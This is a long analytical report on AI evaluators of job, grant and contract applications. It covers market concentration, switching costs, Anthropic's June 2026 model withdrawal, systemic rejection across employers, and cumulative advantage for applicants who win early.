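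Many employers still rely on CVs they do not fully trust. *AI is devaluing resumes, masking identify top talent, research finds* (Barth, 2026) reports on a survey of 998 hiring leaders. Only a third were very confident that CVs reflect candidates' skills, yet two-thirds started hiring by screening CVs. One of the two firms behind the survey sells pre-employment tests, so it benefits from doubts about CVs.

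Bulla and Mikula examined scores for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*. About 5 percent of proposals now score below the 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent in earlier years. Munger notes in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the scores were very stable from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. Munger has also heard of applicants who scored 94 or 95 out of 100 and were not funded.

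The timing fits the spread of language models but does not prove that they caused the jump. The number of applications also rose steeply, and reviewers may have changed how they mark. Munger calls the evidence "open-and-shut" and describes grant applications as a purely zero-sum game, in which better proposals bring society no benefit. The zero-sum claim goes too far if AI helps applicants plan better research as well as describe it better. Munger is more convincing on incentives: if funding resembles a lottery, each researcher should submit more proposals, so funders will receive even more of them.

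These findings are relevant to the second link as well as the third. The loss of information could make even a weak self-preference important, because a small bonus matters more when scores are close together, as Gemma's were on British proposals. It could also make self-preference matter less, if institutions respond by giving less weight to the text.

### Do institutions gain by following applicants?

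AI-written applications give institutions a reason to buy an AI evaluator. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI in Assessments and Evaluations* (2025), a Canadian government foresight note, describes institutions turning to AI because AI-written applications are flooding them. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Malthusian trap" in which proposals outgrow the capacity of human reviewers. This resembles the loop in the claim, since more AI writing leads to more AI evaluation, which may reward more AI writing. But an overloaded grant agency can solve its problem with any provider's evaluator, so the loop enlarges the market for all providers without favouring A.

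Applicants' use of A gives A a particular advantage only if it makes A's evaluator more useful to institutions compared with B's. Self-preference doesn't have this effect. If nearly everyone writes with A, A's evaluator adds the same bonus to nearly every application, so the ranking barely changes. B's evaluator also does little damage, because hardly anyone writes with B. Self-preference distorts the ranking most when the pool is evenly mixed, so that is when an institution has the strongest reason to avoid it.

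Bundled software, integration and familiarity could also lead an institution to A. No study has tested whether any of them makes institutions follow applicants, so the case rests on reasoning:

- A city might already pay for an office package that includes A's model, and get the evaluator at little extra cost. Many local companies might have the same package and write their bids with it. The two sides would then match because they bought the same software, and neither would have followed the other.
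- An evaluator that connects to an employer's existing records saves work. Past the Bots' *LinkedIn Hiring Assistant 2 and the Rise of Recruiter-Side AI Agents* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells CV checks, describes a LinkedIn tool that remembers how a company has hired before and integrates with its applicant tracking system. Those records would be just as useful if every applicant wrote with a competitor's model.
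- Officials who write with A every day may trust it more as an evaluator. This depends on what the officials use, although widespread use among the public would make it likelier that they use A too.

Records of applicants' past work are a more plausible reason for institutions and applicants to settle on the same provider. On Freelancer.com, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46 cut afterwards, while the value of a tailored proposal fell. The platform holds the ratings and work histories behind that score. As text becomes less informative, employers have more reason to use the platform with reliable records on the most applicants, and applicants have more reason to build a record on the platform employers use. This is an indirect network effect, and a provider that ran a jobs platform of the kind OpenAI has described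 could benefit from it. But the advantage would come from the records, so it would exist even if the evaluator had no preference for any writer model, and a provider that only sold access to a model would not have it.

#### The case for a neutral evaluator

An institution that wants the best applicants has a reason to avoid any evaluator that rewards applicants for their choice of software. In tests by Pagan and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most neutral between writer models when evaluators saw both the CV and the letter, and DeepSeek V3.2 showed more than twice as much bias. When evaluators saw only the letter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most neutral. Institutions that care most about neutrality might therefore choose different providers, depending on which documents they ask for.

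A provider that sells to both groups faces a conflict. Applicants will pay more for a writing model whose text gets higher scores from the common evaluator, while institutions should pay more for an evaluator that isn't biased towards any writing model. If the provider removes the bias to please institutions, applicants lose their reason to choose the same provider as them. If it keeps the bias, a competitor can advertise a fairer evaluator.

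This pressure works only if institutions test for the bias, because an employer never meets the strong candidates its evaluator wrongly filters out. A biased evaluator could keep its customers for years if none of them compared it with another.

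## Is the market likely to tip to one provider, as social media did?

The market for AI models seems unlikely to tip to one provider as social media did. An institution gains little from using the same evaluator as other institutions, many businesses already pay for two providers, and a different provider has recently taken the lead. But data, switching costs and distribution can also concentrate a market, and their effect is stronger for the software built around a model than for the model itself. The evidence concerns the first link (many institutions choosing the same evaluator) and the fifth (the cost of leaving), but very little of it comes from institutions that score applications.

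### How an evaluator differs from a social network

| | Social network | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to be where others are | Friends and audiences use it | Little, unless it belongs to a jobs platform |
| What a new user adds | Contacts and posts for other users, data for the company | Fees, and data if the contract lets the provider reuse applications |
| What a user loses by leaving | Contacts, followers and old posts | Tested prompts, validated cut-offs and comparable scores |
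| Using several at once | Easy, though each takes time | Easy in a trial, harder in a real decision because two evaluators can disagree |

Someone who quits a social network on their own loses touch with everyone who stays, so a group of friends has to move together. A city can replace the model that evaluates its bids without asking any other city, and its bidders may never notice. Switching can still be difficult, but it doesn't get harder as more cities use the same model.

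Even real network effects do not guarantee a lasting lead. Stucke and Ezrachi cite a count of 209 platforms that failed over 20 years. About 85 percent were transaction platforms, which match buyers with sellers, and these lasted 4.6 years on average. The count covers only failures, so it gives no survival rate, but it is a reason for caution about any new jobs platform.

### Increasing returns

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market can tip by chance when a technology gains value with each adopter. In a version of his argument for evaluators, half of all institutions get 10 points more value from provider A's model, and the other half get 10 points more from B's. They choose one after another in random order, and each earlier adopter adds r points to a provider's value. Once A's lead in adopters passes 10/r, even institutions that would otherwise prefer B choose A, so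 the lead can only grow.

If r is 1, a lead of about 10 is enough to tip the market, and random choices give A or B that lead after roughly 100 adoptions on average. If r is 0.1, the lead must be about 100, which takes roughly 10,000 adoptions. If r is zero, the market never tips and each provider keeps about half of it.

For a social network, r is large because people join to reach the other users. For an evaluator, r is probably small. Another city's use of A might produce a few more consultants who know the model, or an audit that others can read, and some of that knowledge would also help B's customers.

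Arthur's basic model also holds each technology's own quality fixed, whereas AI providers release new models every few months. Suppose A leads by 300 adopters and r is 0.1. B can win back the institutions that naturally prefer it with a new model worth just over 20 points more than its last. If r were 1, the improvement would have to exceed 290 points. Frequent releases can therefore undo a lead when increasing returns are weak, but would have little effect when they are strong.

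### Does the evaluator learn from its customers?

Data could raise r. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for others, from learning within a user, where it improves the product only for that customer. Learning across users can create a network effect, while learning within a user creates a switching cost.

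An AI evaluator could learn from many users if officials in different cities corrected its scores and the provider trained on the corrections, but several things limit this. A city learns how the winning bidder performed but not how the losers would have performed, so the provider can't use the data to check for wrongful rejections. Cities also use different criteria, and later corrections probably teach a model less than earlier ones. Some funders won't let their data out. UKRI, for example, had the models for its scoring test run on a system with no internet connection.

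Other customers also dislike sharing data. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". Customers would probably resist more if a provider asked to train on their confidential bids rather than only retain data for security.

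Learning from customers need not produce a single winner either. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithms Compete, Who Wins?* (2020) describes research by James Zou, Antonio Ginart and Eva Zhang on prediction algorithms that compete for users and retrain on data from the users they win. In their mathematical analysis and simulations, each algorithm became better at predicting for the group it already served and worse for everyone else. If evaluators followed the same pattern, A might come to dominate engineering jobs while B dominated medical grants. An engineer would then face A's evaluator in almost every job application, even though A held only part of the market.

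### What would it cost an institution to leave?

Farrell and Klemperer describe how sellers compete for customers who will later find it hard to leave, for example with introductory discounts, and then profit from them. A city that has used A's evaluator for three years has made three investments that could put it in this position:

- **Prompts.** Staff have adjusted the instructions until the model applies the city's criteria sensibly. They can give the same text to B's model, but they have to test it again because B's model may interpret it differently.
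- **Validated scores.** The city has checked A's scores against its officials' judgements and chosen a cut-off, perhaps 70 out of 100. A score of 70 from B may mean something else, so the city has to run both models on old bids and set a new cut-off.
- **Records.** A company that scored 74 last year and 68 this year seems to have submitted a weaker bid. If the city changed models in between, the comparison means little.

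How hard it is to change models depends partly on how an institution uses the scores. If different models rank applicants in nearly the same order, as they did for Pagan and colleagues, a grant agency that always sends its top 60 proposals to a panel could switch with less disruption than a city that requires 70 points. Switching is also easier because the city owns its past bids and can test B's model on all of them, whereas someone who leaves a social network cannot take their friends along.

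Changing versions takes some of the same work as changing provider. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less, so many of its customers evidently move to new models quickly. An institution that already has to revalidate its scores for provider A's next model can test provider B's at the same time with little extra work. But an institution that puts comparable scores first wants to keep an old model unchanged for years, which is easiest with an open-weight model on its own computers.

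#### Why falling prices may not make institutions switch

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Kharazian (2026) observes in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that cheaper models are already reducing business spending on AI and threaten the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Lower prices may give an institution that scores applications little reason to switch providers. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. According to The Next Web, Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output at its launch, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the grant agency's 400 proposals average 20,000 tokens each and the model writes 1,000 tokens about each one, a round costs about $100 with Fable 5 and $52 with GPT-5.5. The $48 saved would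 not pay for one day of an official's time to revalidate the scores, and even a free competitor would save only $100.

Low prices have more effect on multi-homing. The agency could run a second provider's model on every proposal for another $52 and see where the two models disagree. It would have to validate both, but would then have a tested replacement if either became unavailable.

### Market shares and the use of several providers

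#### Model access for businesses

Ramp, an American payments company, tracks the share of its business customers that pay each AI provider. In October 2025, 35.8 percent paid OpenAI and 14.3 percent paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). By April 2026, Anthropic led with 34.4 percent to OpenAI's 32.3 percent. The Decoder, which reported the change, notes that Ramp's customers are mostly American and that its index doesn't measure how much they spend.

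OpenAI's lead of more than 21 percentage points over Anthropic disappeared in six months. Strong increasing returns should have enlarged it. Anthropic gained 20 points while OpenAI lost only 3.5, so Anthropic probably grew mainly by adding customers who were new to paid AI or who kept paying OpenAI as well. Ramp's lead economist reported in February that 16 percent of businesses paid for both, up from 8 percent a year earlier (Kharazian 2026). If the overlap was still 16 percent in April, nearly half of each provider's customers also paid the other.

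Kharazian offers two explanations for the overlap. Different teams may prefer different models, in which case multi-homing could last. Or businesses may be trying Anthropic as a second supplier before they settle on one, in which case the overlap will shrink. Neither explanation implies that a business uses two models for the same task. A city whose engineers write code with one model and whose purchasing office scores bids with another counts as a multi-homing customer, but one model still scores all its bids.

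The most capable model also changes often. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this a slowdown and attributes it partly to customers disliking several Claude models when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. By mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

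These changes all took place among a few companies. According to the title of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, two firms take most of the revenue that goes to AI start-ups, a category that excludes Google. A market can be highly concentrated without tipping to one provider. If two providers each served half of all institutions, most applicants would still face the same two evaluators.

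#### Consumer chatbots and hiring software

The provider with the most popular consumer chatbot may not be the one that most businesses pay. Chatbot market shares help predict which writer model applicants will choose in the third link, because many will use whatever chatbot they already have, but they are poor evidence of which evaluator a city will buy. Contracts also help providers keep business customers, whereas consumers stay out of habit, according to PitchBook (2026), a financial data company.

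No comparable count exists for hiring software, so the pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues is still the best evidence of shared evaluators. A single vendor may also use several language models. The law firm Steptoe says that Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, does this. If a screening vendor did the same, its customers could be tied to the vendor while the vendor moved freely between model providers.

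### What pushes towards concentration?

**Compute** limits how many companies can build a leading model. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases. Few competitors can raise such sums. But Anthropic must pay much of what it has committed even if customers use its models little, so it has a strong reason to compete for them.

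Much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. To reduce the risk of losing that revenue, Anthropic increasingly offers businesses discounts in return for multi-year deals with a minimum spend that they cannot cancel. Farrell and Klemperer describe this kind of bargain, in which customers get a discount first and lose freedom later. A right to leave also poses little risk to a provider if customers would have to redo months of validation to switch.

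**Distribution** favours companies that already supply an institution. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through Amazon and Google. A city that already has a contract with a cloud company can add a model without a new tender. The same contract may offer competing models, so it can tie the city more to the cloud company than to the model's maker.

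**Certification** could have a similar effect. If public buyers accept only evaluators that have passed a security review or bias audit, large providers have an advantage over small ones because they can spread the cost over thousands of customers. Each certificate might also cover only one version of a model, which would slow the frequent changes that now keep the market open.

**Bundling** AI with office software favours the maker of the package an institution already pays for. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) lists bundling among the ways a dominant firm might use AI to exclude competitors. But it also notes that companies can enter a market more easily when they have access to adaptable models that work with other systems.

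Convenience matters too. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) argue that most people use one general model for everything because it is easier, even when another would do a particular task better. They propose routers, programs that send each request to the most suitable model. Several of these researchers work for Martian, a routing company. Routing is awkward for evaluating bids because the city cannot compare scores if A's model scores one bid and B's model scores the next. To multi-home within one tender, the city has to run both models on every bid.

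### The withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, many customers lost access to a leading AI model in a single evening. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, it received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

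The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that messaged Fable 5 about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to cut off "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026), so buying the same model from a second seller gave no protection.

If an agency had scored 250 of its 400 proposals with Fable 5 by that evening, it would have had to start again with another model, because the new model's scores for the remaining 150 would not have been comparable with the first 250. No such case is known, and three days was hardly long enough for any institution to validate Fable 5 as an evaluator.

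#### What customers did

The easiest replacement came from the same company. The error message Willison received told users to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. But a writer at ServeTheHome had to stop a software project because the older Claude models were much less accurate at it. More than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

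The closest thing to a measure of switching comes from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) calculated each company's weekly share of the text that users sent.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
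| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that China's Z.ai took most of what Anthropic lost. The daily figures make this doubtful. Use of Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, was below its usual level of 63 billion tokens a day on each of the three days after the withdrawal, including a working Monday. It jumped to 231 billion on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model at a tenth of Fable 5's price. The launch may explain the increase better than the ban. Z.ai's usual 63 billion tokens a day was also nearly 2 percent of the traffic in the first week, so its starting share was not zero.

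Anthropic's loss was also small. Its traffic fell by about 5 percent, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the second week of June to 5.63 trillion in the fourth. The later figure was still about a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out, because OpenRouter's total traffic had grown. Most of these customers seem to have stayed with Anthropic and used its other models.

Some developers can nevertheless move very quickly. GLM-5.1's traffic reached 345 billion tokens on 17 June and fell to 67 billion two days later, as GLM-5.2 took over. Kilo, which makes coding software, also reported a switch. It said in *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* that MiniMax's open-weight M3 had been the third most popular model among Kilo's OpenRouter users since the withdrawal. But MiniMax's share of all OpenRouter traffic fell over the same period, so Kilo's customers may not have been typical.

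#### How good a test was it?

OpenRouter's users switch models unusually readily, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. A city with one contract and one validated evaluator would take much longer to switch. The withdrawal also removed a new model for less than three weeks and left the rest of Anthropic's range in place, so few customers had to leave the provider. The US government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had estimated on 18 June that the episode would change Anthropic's financial outlook very little.

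In an earlier order, in February 2026, the US president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models altogether, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering (summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Those agencies had to change provider, not just model. A record of how long each agency took and what it had to revalidate would be far better evidence for the fifth link in public institutions than OpenRouter's traffic.

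### Which layer could tip?

The model is the layer least likely to tip to one provider. Model makers compete closely, developers can switch models in days, and open-weight models give institutions an alternative that no provider can switch off. But the cost of training will probably keep the number of leading makers small.

A screening vendor has a stronger hold on its customers because it stores their records and fits into their hiring process, but these are only switching costs. The market could tip if a vendor also let applicants reuse one profile with many employers, because applicants and employers would each have a reason to choose the vendor the other used. The vendor would then be a jobs platform, with the same network effect that ratings create on Freelancer.com.

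The most plausible way for the market to tip to one provider is through a software suite. A single provider could supply the program the sensor company uses to write its bid, the portal where it submits the bid and the evaluator that scores it. To leave, the city would have to replace several connected products. Stucke and Ezrachi attribute the lasting power of companies such as Google and Microsoft to this kind of ecosystem, in which each product strengthens the others. There are no public data on how many institutions score applications inside such a suite, so this argument relies on how these companies gained power in other markets.

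A dominant suite would not automatically make one model dominant, because its owner could use different models for different customers or replace a model whenever a cheaper one appeared. A dominant model provider is most plausible where the suite's owner also makes the model and installs it by default. Google, for example, sells both an office suite and its own Gemini models.

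## How could one verdict affect the next contract, job or grant?

An AI evaluator's verdict can affect an applicant's later chances in two ways. If many institutions choose the same evaluator, which is the first link, it can make the same mistake about the applicant at several of them, even if none knows what the others decided. A win can also enter the applicant's record and strengthen the next application. This is the fourth link, cumulative advantage, and it can operate even if every institution uses a different evaluator.

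Suppose provider A's model wrongly treats the sensor company's small staff as a sign that it cannot deliver. The city and the grant agency both mark the company down, although neither knows about the other's decision. Now suppose the model makes no such mistake and the company wins the city contract. If its grant proposal then names the city as a satisfied customer, the city's decision has changed the company's chances of getting the grant.

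### The same rejection at every employer

The best evidence of repeated rejection in real hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor of game-based assessments. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for 3.4 million applicants, who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". About 42 percent of applications scored below 0.5. Employers probably rejected nearly all of them without further review, since the average position received 2,404 applications.

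Pymetrics stores applicants' game results and reuses them for 330 days, rather than having them play again for each employer. Someone who played badly because they were ill that day would have the same results used in every application they made to a pymetrics client during that time.

#### What would happen by chance?

Some people will be rejected by every employer even if employers decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate of this systemic rejection with the rate expected under independence, which is the rate at which randomly chosen applicants, one for each position, would all be rejected.

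If four decisions were independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, an applicant would be rejected all four times about 3 percent of the time (0.418 to the fourth power). In the pymetrics data, 10 percent of people with four applications were rejected every time. For ten applications, the same calculation gives 0.02 percent, while the observed rate was 4 percent. Bommasani and colleagues use each position's own rejection rate, so their baselines differ somewhat, but they also find more systemic rejection than independence predicts for every number of applications.

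The baseline also assumes that applicants are all alike, so the excess is not a count of mistakes. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80 percent chance of passing each assessment and the other half have a 36 percent chance, which gives the 58 percent average seen at pymetrics. Even if four employers assess them independently, 8.5 percent of applicants will fail all four. Ordinary differences between people could explain much of the gap at four applications. At ten applications, the same split gives only 0.6 percent, so the observed 4 percent would require larger differences or correlated evaluators.

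Bommasani and colleagues tested their baseline on an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The baseline predicted systemic rejection very accurately. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that make some real applicants fail repeatedly. The comparison therefore cannot show that real applicants would receive independent verdicts if employers used different vendors.

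The pymetrics records contain no outside measure of how good the applicants were. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith in *Q&A* (2026) that the study has no causal evidence. The study shows that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how many of them an independent evaluator would have accepted.

#### Could applicants escape by applying elsewhere?

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them, so someone who fails repeatedly may be applying for the wrong jobs.

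But few people can apply for everything. In a more realistic simulation, applicants applied only to positions that shared applicants with their own. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 in the baseline. Passing the games only gets an application to a recruiter, so getting a job would take more applications.

The main cause of this clustering was probably that different models gave similar weight to the same stored results. Employers using an identical model did not cause most of it, because very few people applied to two companies that shared one, even though 42 models served more than one company. A language model that evaluates a new text for each application is less likely to repeat an error. It would do so mainly if the error concerned something that stays the same, such as the applicant's CV, writing style or company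 name.

#### Do language models agree on whom to reject?

Changing the provider may not help an applicant either. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested open-weight models from ten providers, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral. In each test, they gave a model one vacancy and two candidate profiles and asked it whom to invite to an interview. The profiles covered 76 occupations, and the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age.

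The researchers compared each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate of systemic exclusion across the models rose from 5.6 percent to 17.3 percent. Part of this rise is good for employers, because the post-trained models were also better at choosing by skills and experience, and competent evaluators who compare the same two people should all reject the weaker candidate.

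But the rate also varied between demographic groups, from 12.2 to 21.7 percent, mainly because of age. Eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older candidates after post-training, and the average fall was 3.6 percent. The experiment is evidence that language models can repeat a bias across employers, but no single provider caused this bias, so an older engineer could face it even if ten equal providers shared the market.

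### Does a shared evaluator leave more people without a job?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that unemployment does not rise when all employers share an evaluator, because the number of jobs decides how many people go without work. If 90 employers each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates miss out whether or not the employers share a ranking. A candidate whom the first employer passes over may be the best one left for the second.

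The pymetrics figures fit this reply. The average position had about 1,400 applicants left after the games, more than enough to fill it. Applicants who failed everywhere lost their chance at those jobs, but other applicants presumably filled them.

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a candidate can miss out everywhere without coming last on every list, so they reject one argument that separate evaluators protect people. Suppose two firms each hire one of three people. One firm ranks them A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job despite coming second on both lists. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B misses out again.

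Applicants may do better on average under a shared evaluator. In a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, candidates prefer different firms. With a shared evaluator, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they most want, whereas with separate evaluators a candidate may get an offer only from their third choice. The same number of people are hired either way, so applicants gain on average from the better matches. But the gain goes to the people who are hired, not to someone the shared evaluator underrates.

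In Peng and Garg's model, separate evaluators also give an advantage to people who send more applications, because each application is another independent chance. A shared evaluator removes this advantage. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people who send more applications tend to be wealthier.

#### When the number of winners can change

The argument from a fixed number of jobs assumes that employers fill all their posts. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) shows how a shared score could leave some posts empty. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the two best candidates have a 90 and an 80 percent chance of passing. If both firms interview the top candidate and would reach the same verdict, they make a combined average of 0.9 hires. If one firm interviews the second candidate instead, the average rises to 1.7.

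A firm that expects this crowding has a reason to avoid it, since an 80 percent chance of a hire is better than half of a 90 percent chance. But firms rarely know whom their competitors are interviewing. Baek and colleagues calculate that a firm might need hundreds of observations to learn from its own results which group of applicants offers better odds. Firms that cannot tell may keep interviewing the same people, which wastes interviews and leaves jobs unfilled.

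Contracts and grants raise a different problem, because one applicant can win several. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking can exclude more people when one person can win multiple prizes, as when the same actor wins every film award. Suppose three funders each give one grant, and ten equally good researchers apply to all three. A shared ranking could give one researcher all three grants and leave nine with none. If each funder chose independently and at random, an average of about 7.3 researchers would get none.

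Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit this, since nobody would watch a second awards show that always picked the same winners as the first. That pressure seems weaker for a city or a grant agency, which wouldn't lose an audience by choosing the same winner as another institution. Systemic rejection is therefore a greater concern for contracts and grants than for jobs, although nearly all the evidence comes from jobs.

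Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that a shared evaluator would leave the same people jobless every year, because any good evaluator would respond to new credentials and recent performance. But someone who isn't hired this year gains less work experience, so even a fair evaluator may rank them lower next year.

### How a win strengthens the next application

Winners may have been better than losers from the start, so comparing the two groups does not show that winning helps. Researchers can instead compare applicants who finished just above and just below the cutoff for a prize. These two groups should be nearly identical, so a large difference in their later careers probably comes from the prize.

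Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) applied this method to Dutch research grants in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, named after the sociologists' term for cumulative advantage in science. They compared applicants who narrowly won the Veni grant, an award for early-career researchers, with those who narrowly missed it. The narrow winners went on to collect more than twice as much research funding, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. The Scientist's *Study* reports that this gap built up over eight years.

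Narrow winners from the rounds between 2000 and 2008 were also 50 percent more likely than narrow losers to be professors by the start of 2018, according to Bol's *Inequality in science funding* (2018). This is the clearest documented case of one kind of award affecting another.

Three mechanisms could produce such a gap, and only one of them depends on how evaluators judge an application:

- Winners may apply more often. In the Dutch case, narrow losers were less likely to apply for other grants, which explains part of the difference in funding. No evaluator can give money to someone who has stopped applying.
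- Winners can do more work. A grant pays for time, equipment and assistants, and their results improve the next proposal.
- Evaluators may treat the win itself as evidence of quality. They may also do so indirectly: *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation* notes that American grant reviewers must consider past achievements, so work that an earlier award paid for helps in the next competition.

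*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, suggests that winning a grant can lead to more funding even when it doesn't lead to better work. Winners later brought in more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but the sample as a whole showed no other differences in academic output. Among women, however, winners improved their citations and influence more than unsuccessful applicants did.

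These studies are strong evidence for the fourth link in research funding, but people, not AI, made the decisions. They also measure the effect on applicants near the funding cutoff, whom the panel could easily have funded or rejected. A researcher whom every panel rates highly may recover from one rejection much more easily.

### How much could a small advantage grow?

A simple model shows how a record could enlarge an evaluator's bias. Suppose the sensor company's chance of winning a tender depends only on its quality and on whether it won the last one. Let r be the difference between its chances after a win and after a loss. If r is 0.1, the company might have a 28 percent chance after a win and an 18 percent chance after a loss. Over many tenders, it would win 20 percent.

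Suppose an evaluator's bias adds a constant edge, e, to the company's chance in every tender. The extra wins from this edge raise later chances by r, and the further wins raise them again. The total edge is e + er + er² + …, which equals e/(1 − r). The table uses an edge, e, of 5 percentage points.

| r | Chance after a loss | Chance after a win | Long-run chance without the edge | Long-run chance with the edge | Total advantage |
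|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| 0.1 | 18% | 28% | 20% | 25.6% | 5.6 points |
| 0.25 | 15% | 40% | 20% | 26.7% | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 10 points |

If the company makes 20 bids a year and its record does not matter, an edge of 5 percentage points brings one extra win a year. The edge brings 1.1 extra wins at r = 0.1 and two at r = 0.5. In the cases that look realistic, most of the harm therefore comes from the bias itself, and the record adds a little. The record would double the effect only if it made a very large difference, such as a 60 percent chance of winning after a win against 10 percent after a loss.

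If the evaluator favours the company in only one tender and a neutral one then replaces it, the company's advantage fades, and after t more tenders it is e times r to the power t. At r = 0.1, the 5-point advantage falls to 0.5 points in the next tender and 0.05 in the one after that. At r = 0.5, it falls to 2.5 points, then 1.25, and is less than 0.2 after five tenders.

#### When early luck lasts

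The advantage fades in this model because only the latest result counts. If evaluators count every past win, early luck can last indefinitely. A Pólya urn, a standard model of this process, begins with one red ball for the sensor company and one blue ball for a competitor. For each tender, someone draws a ball at random. The company it represents wins, and the ball goes back into the urn with another of the same colour.

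If the sensor company wins the first draw, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, so the company can expect to win two-thirds of all later tenders. If it loses the first draw, it can expect to win one-third. This gap never shrinks, although the two companies are equally good. Each company's share eventually settles at a level set by chance, and every level between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely.

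Early luck matters less for applicants who already have a record. If the urn begins with ten balls of each colour, the first draw moves the two companies' expected shares to about 52 and 48 percent. An evaluator's bias would therefore do the most lasting damage to newcomers, such as a researcher applying for a first grant or a company bidding for its first public contract.

Real records probably fall between these two models. An academic CV lists every grant its owner has won, which resembles the urn. A buyer that asks only for recent references ignores old wins, as in the first model. The Dutch results show that a single decision can matter for years, but they do not give a value for r because they measure total funding and promotion, not the chance of winning the next application.

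### Do AI evaluators reward past success?

Replacing human reviewers with an AI evaluator could raise or lower r. On Freelancer.com, a good reputation helped applicants more after ChatGPT made written proposals less informative, which suggests that AI writing can raise r. But human employers made those hiring decisions, and the evidence on AI evaluators is mixed.

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one person: an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher or a tenured professor. Models that always rewarded status would have chosen the tenured professor.

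GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more than 90 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured the PhD candidate for articles and datasets, but chose the tenured professor in 73 percent of CV requests. In their explanations, the models described PhD candidates as being at a vulnerable career stage and professors as trustworthy and accountable.

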